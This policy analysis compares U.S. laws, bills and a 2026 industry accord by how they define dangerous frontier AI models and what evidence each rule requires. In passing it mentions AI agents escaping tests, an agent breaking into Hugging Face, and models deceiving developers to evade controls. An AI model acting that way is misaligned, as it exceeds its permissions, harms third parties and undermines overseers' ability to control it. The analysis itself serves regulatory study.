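Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to correct it. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer knows this number before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. But it measures the size of the project, not the danger. A small model distilled from a stronger one might be better at hacking than an older model trained with far more computing power.

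A definition based on tested capability is closer to what officials worry about. The evidence is a test result, such as how often a model takes over a simulated network. Someone has to choose the tests, make sure that safeguards aren't hiding what the model can do, and set the score that counts as dangerous. This is workable for hacking but much harder for biology, where written tests may exaggerate what a novice could do and laboratory trials take months.

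An incident is an event such as the theft of a model's parameters or an AI agent's escape from a test. The evidence usually comes from the developer, which has to notice the event and admit to it. A rule based on incidents does not protect against the first one, though it can help officials prevent the next.

The harm threshold is a number of deaths or injuries, or an amount of money. If a law punishes a company for causing that much harm, a court needs proof that the model contributed, which is difficult to get. Legislators more often require developers to assess the risk of such harm in advance. That assessment is a forecast that depends on the same unknown quantities as the expected-harm formula.

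Most laws combine triggers. Computing power typically determines which developers a law covers, and test results, incidents or forecasts of harm determine what those developers must do.

### The 2023 order's thresholds

Biden's order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its size and partly by its dangerous capabilities. One example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Another was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, which fairly describes what Mythos could do two and a half years later. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

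The weapons clause explained the purpose of the reporting rule, but the rule initially applied to models based on the computing power used to train them, not on measurements of these abilities. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, developers had to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly five times outside estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of the time. They had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests.

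For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. The lower threshold made sense because biological design tools are much smaller than chatbots. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so only the lower threshold would have covered it.

The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. These reporting rules did not let the government stop a release, and they ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

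### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same figure as in Biden's order. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its published commitments.

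SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

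The cyber clause covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. In the attacks investigators have documented so far, people chose the targets and supervised the work, even when AI did most of it. A developer's lawyer could reasonably argue that such an attack had meaningful human oversight and so fell outside the clause, however much damage it did. The CBRN clause does not have this gap, because it covers assistance to a person.

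SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. This builds a version of uplift into the law, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little. The exclusion doesn't necessarily cover help with working out why a user's particular experiment failed, because no textbook contains that answer.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both state laws require the damage to come from a "single incident," a limit that a June 2026 federal draft left out. If a criminal group used a model in 40 attacks that each did $50 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. Adding up separate attacks would fit the recorded cases better, because AI has mostly let attackers do more of what they already did.

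Most of California's categories of reportable incident require actual harm. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, so the law would probably have required a report only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in that way.

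New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of doing $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban, and neither state's law lets officials block a model before release. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

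### The Latta amendment

In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Bob Latta (2026), an Ohio Republican, proposed one of the broadest definitions in Congress. It covers AI that could "substantially facilitate" the making or use of CBRN weapons or of an "offensive cyber weapon". It also covers AI that could disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human control, improve itself dangerously, or fall into the hands of hostile states. The measure would have placed no new duty on AI developers to test their models.

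The amendment would have created an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. It would have let companies share information about these risks. It would also have let them agree to delay or limit a model if they first described the risk and the planned restriction to the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have had to prove its good faith, and the government could have asked a judge to stop an arrangement that was actually anticompetitive.

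The exemption would make it easier for developers to slow down together. Several chief executives called for a slowdown in September, but a formal agreement among them could have led to a lawsuit. But large companies could use a shared safety concern to hold back smaller competitors, and the notice requirement gives officials only a limited way to prevent that.

Latta's amendment, dated June 18, 2026, was for a print of what appears to be the House's annual defence authorization bill. Such an amendment reaches the House floor only if the Rules Committee allows it. On July 23, Latta joined Senators Schiff and Banks and Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, in introducing a separate bill with much the same purpose, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office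 of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), the bill would let industry share information about threats such as distillation and coordinate responses. Its introduction suggests that the sponsors weren't counting on the amendment to become law.

The three definitions call for different evidence about weapons.

| Rule | Key words on CBRN weapons | Size of harm | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Not set | Trials of novices with and without a model |
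| SB 53, 2026 | "Expert-level assistance" | More than 50 people, or $1 billion, in a single incident | Comparison with experts, plus a forecast of harm |
| Latta amendment, 2026 | "Substantially facilitate" | Not set | Signs that a model could greatly help anyone, including a state |

Whether a model counts as having a dangerous capability can depend on how the definition is worded. Models from mid-2025 beat most virologists on written questions, which looks like expert-level assistance, but Active Site's laboratory trial didn't show that they lowered the barrier for non-experts. Latta's wording would also cover a model that helped a government laboratory work faster, which is the kind of help that worried Anthropic in its five biological cases.

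A loose definition does little harm in Latta's amendment, because companies that meet it only gain permission to cooperate. If a licensing law used the same wording, a model that writes good chemistry software could need a license.

### The federal bills

Congress has been revising its main House proposal since June 2026, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan supported the draft partly because of Mythos's cyber abilities, according to LawAI. The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The LessWrong essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company reportedly worth $32 billion.

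On July 23 Obernolte introduced a new version as the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. It tied coverage to the 10²⁶-operation threshold and, according to a statement from Obernolte's office, to spending on AI research and development. It cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident required no harm, so it was better suited than California's law to events like the Hugging Face break-in. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objected that the government would see a lot and could still act only on large events.

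By December 4 Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues compared it with two other serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill had promised uniform national standards.

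FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. It would set no binding federal safety standards, and independent verification organizations, private bodies that check developers' models, would do the evaluations. The July text listed CBRN and cyber weapons together in its definition of catastrophic risk. Because the government could block a model without having set a standard for it to meet, a developer would have little way of knowing in advance what might lead to a block.

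Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would check the models. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on December 3. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's existing approach, in which companies waited for officials' agreement in June and July. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

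The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah). They had released an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a stolen model, or an agent that escapes a test, can do damage even if the company never sells it.

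Under SAFE, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. That rule would fit a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not apply when a terrorist deliberately uses a model for help with a pathogen. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, a power that extends well beyond weapons.

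Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR and SAFE proposals as covering dangerous models generally, without singling out a weapon. Much would depend on which tests the new regulator chose. If it mostly tested for hacking because hacking is easiest to score, the law could do little to prevent a pandemic, even if Congress had cited that risk to justify it.

In the Senate, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were working on a different bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz said the bill was about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Besides the duty of care, the bill would let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published the text by mid-September.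 Later that month, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the session between the November election and the new Congress.

| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could block | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Trahan still talking to Obernolte |
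| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Any advanced model without approval | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar talks | In dispute | Certain models judged unsafe | Not among the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared |

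None of these proposals is likely to bind a developer soon. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. SAFE would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If a president signed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. CAISI needs some of that time to hire people and write standards, but about a month after Claude Mythos was first announced, a version of it beat the hardest British cyber range then available.

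### The September 2026 accord

The administration preferred promises, and on September 29 Trump and six companies signed a document known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

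The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

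The first layer includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also directs companies to prevent their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways, a response to the summer's break-ins. The accord describes good management more than it defines danger. A bank uses similar layers to catch fraud, but it also has to follow laws that define fraud. Under the accord, each company decides how much biological help is too much, and an auditor can confirm that a control works without assessing whether its threshold is sensible.

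Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop frontier models, did not sign.

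The promises have since become somewhat more specific. Hashim and colleagues report that Clayton's Super Intelligence Force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. A company that misses the deadline breaks no AI law, but after the events of June it might be reluctant to risk officials' reaction.

### One model under each rule

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue has finished training a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company signed the September accord. In tests, the model takes over a simulated network in 7 of 10 attempts. Biologists say it saves them time, but the results of a small trial with novices are consistent with anything from no effect to a doubling of their success rate. The model hasn't caused an incident or harmed anyone, and the company wants to release it next month.

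| Rule | Would it cover the model? | Trigger | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order, if still in force | Yes | Computing power | The company reports its test results |
| SB 53 | Yes | Computing power, with extra duties because of revenue | The company publishes its framework and risk assessments |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
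| Executive Order 14409 | Probably | The NSA's classified cyber test | The company may offer the government early access |
| Latta amendment, if enacted | Yes | Potential to help with cyber weapons | The company may agree on a delay with competitors |
| FRONTIER, if enacted | Yes, if the revision keeps July's threshold | Computing power | Outside evaluation, and possibly a block |
| MONITOR, if enacted | Probably | Being an advanced model | The company needs approval |
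| SAFE, if enacted | Probably | Being a frontier model | Government testing, and possibly a block |
| September accord | Yes | The company's signature | The company applies its own controls |

No rule now in force would let a state or federal tester stop this release, although the Commerce Department might again try export controls. The strong cyber scores matter directly only to the NSA and under Latta's amendment. The biological result triggers nothing by itself, and an incident rule applies only after something goes wrong.

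If the company in the example had used distillation to get the same abilities with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would probably not apply, and neither would a FRONTIER Act with July's threshold. The NSA could still designate the model, because the model would be just as skilled at hacking. If instead the only change were that the company had $100 million in revenue, SB 53 would still require it to publish a basic report on the model, but not a full safety framework.

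When the biological evidence is uncertain, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, officials could withhold approval until the company produced better evidence that the model was safe. If they insisted on proof, they could withhold it indefinitely, since no experiment can prove that a model gives no uplift at all. If the government instead had to show that the model was dangerous, the same small trial would probably not be enough to block it.

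### Whether anyone can measure the danger

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubts that Congress can yet write a workable test for dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring evaluations before release. Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and objected that cyber and CBRN capabilities "lack agreed evaluation methods". OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies whose models it would evaluate. The proposal also used the term "severe risk" in its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability without defining it.

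Khan compares this with a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of the incidents that operators had to report. Khan also worries that if Congress cancels state laws at once and CAISI needs years to develop its tests, developers could face neither state rules nor a working federal system. The three December proposals largely avoid this problem because they leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the Senate negotiators' plan, which would override state laws.

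A regulator could start from the policies that companies have already published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies on how they evaluate models for severe risks and what they do about those risks. But these policies don't provide an agreed measure, and two companies can reach different conclusions from similar results. Companies also have an interest in setting thresholds that their own models don't cross.

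Congress can also require a judgement about whether a model is dangerous without writing the test into law. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting before release, either by CAISI or by independent verification organizations. Drug law similarly requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but lets the FDA decide which trials are good enough. Leaving the tests to a regulator lets them change as models improve. It also gives the regulator a lot of discretion, so developers need published reasons for its decisions and a chance to appeal.

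Khan's objection is much stronger for biology than for hacking. British and American testers can use a shared set of cyber tests, as in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, to rank models by how well they attack networks, and that ranking is enough to decide which models deserve a closer look. Biology has no equivalent, because the Virology Capabilities Test no longer separates the best models from one another and the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

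Congress could attach different consequences to different strengths of evidence. It could use computing power to determine which developers must submit to testing, which wouldn't require agreement about which models are dangerous. If a model's results on a written biology test were worrying, Congress could require stronger filters and checks on users, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. Blocking a release could require stronger evidence, such as expert findings that the model gives substantial help with the hardest steps of making a weapon and that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this.

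Testing also depends on having people to run the tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Private evaluators could add capacity, but developers might favour lenient ones. The July FRONTIER Act would have required congressional auditors to report each year on whether the evaluators were still independent. Khan thinks government testers could be both faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.
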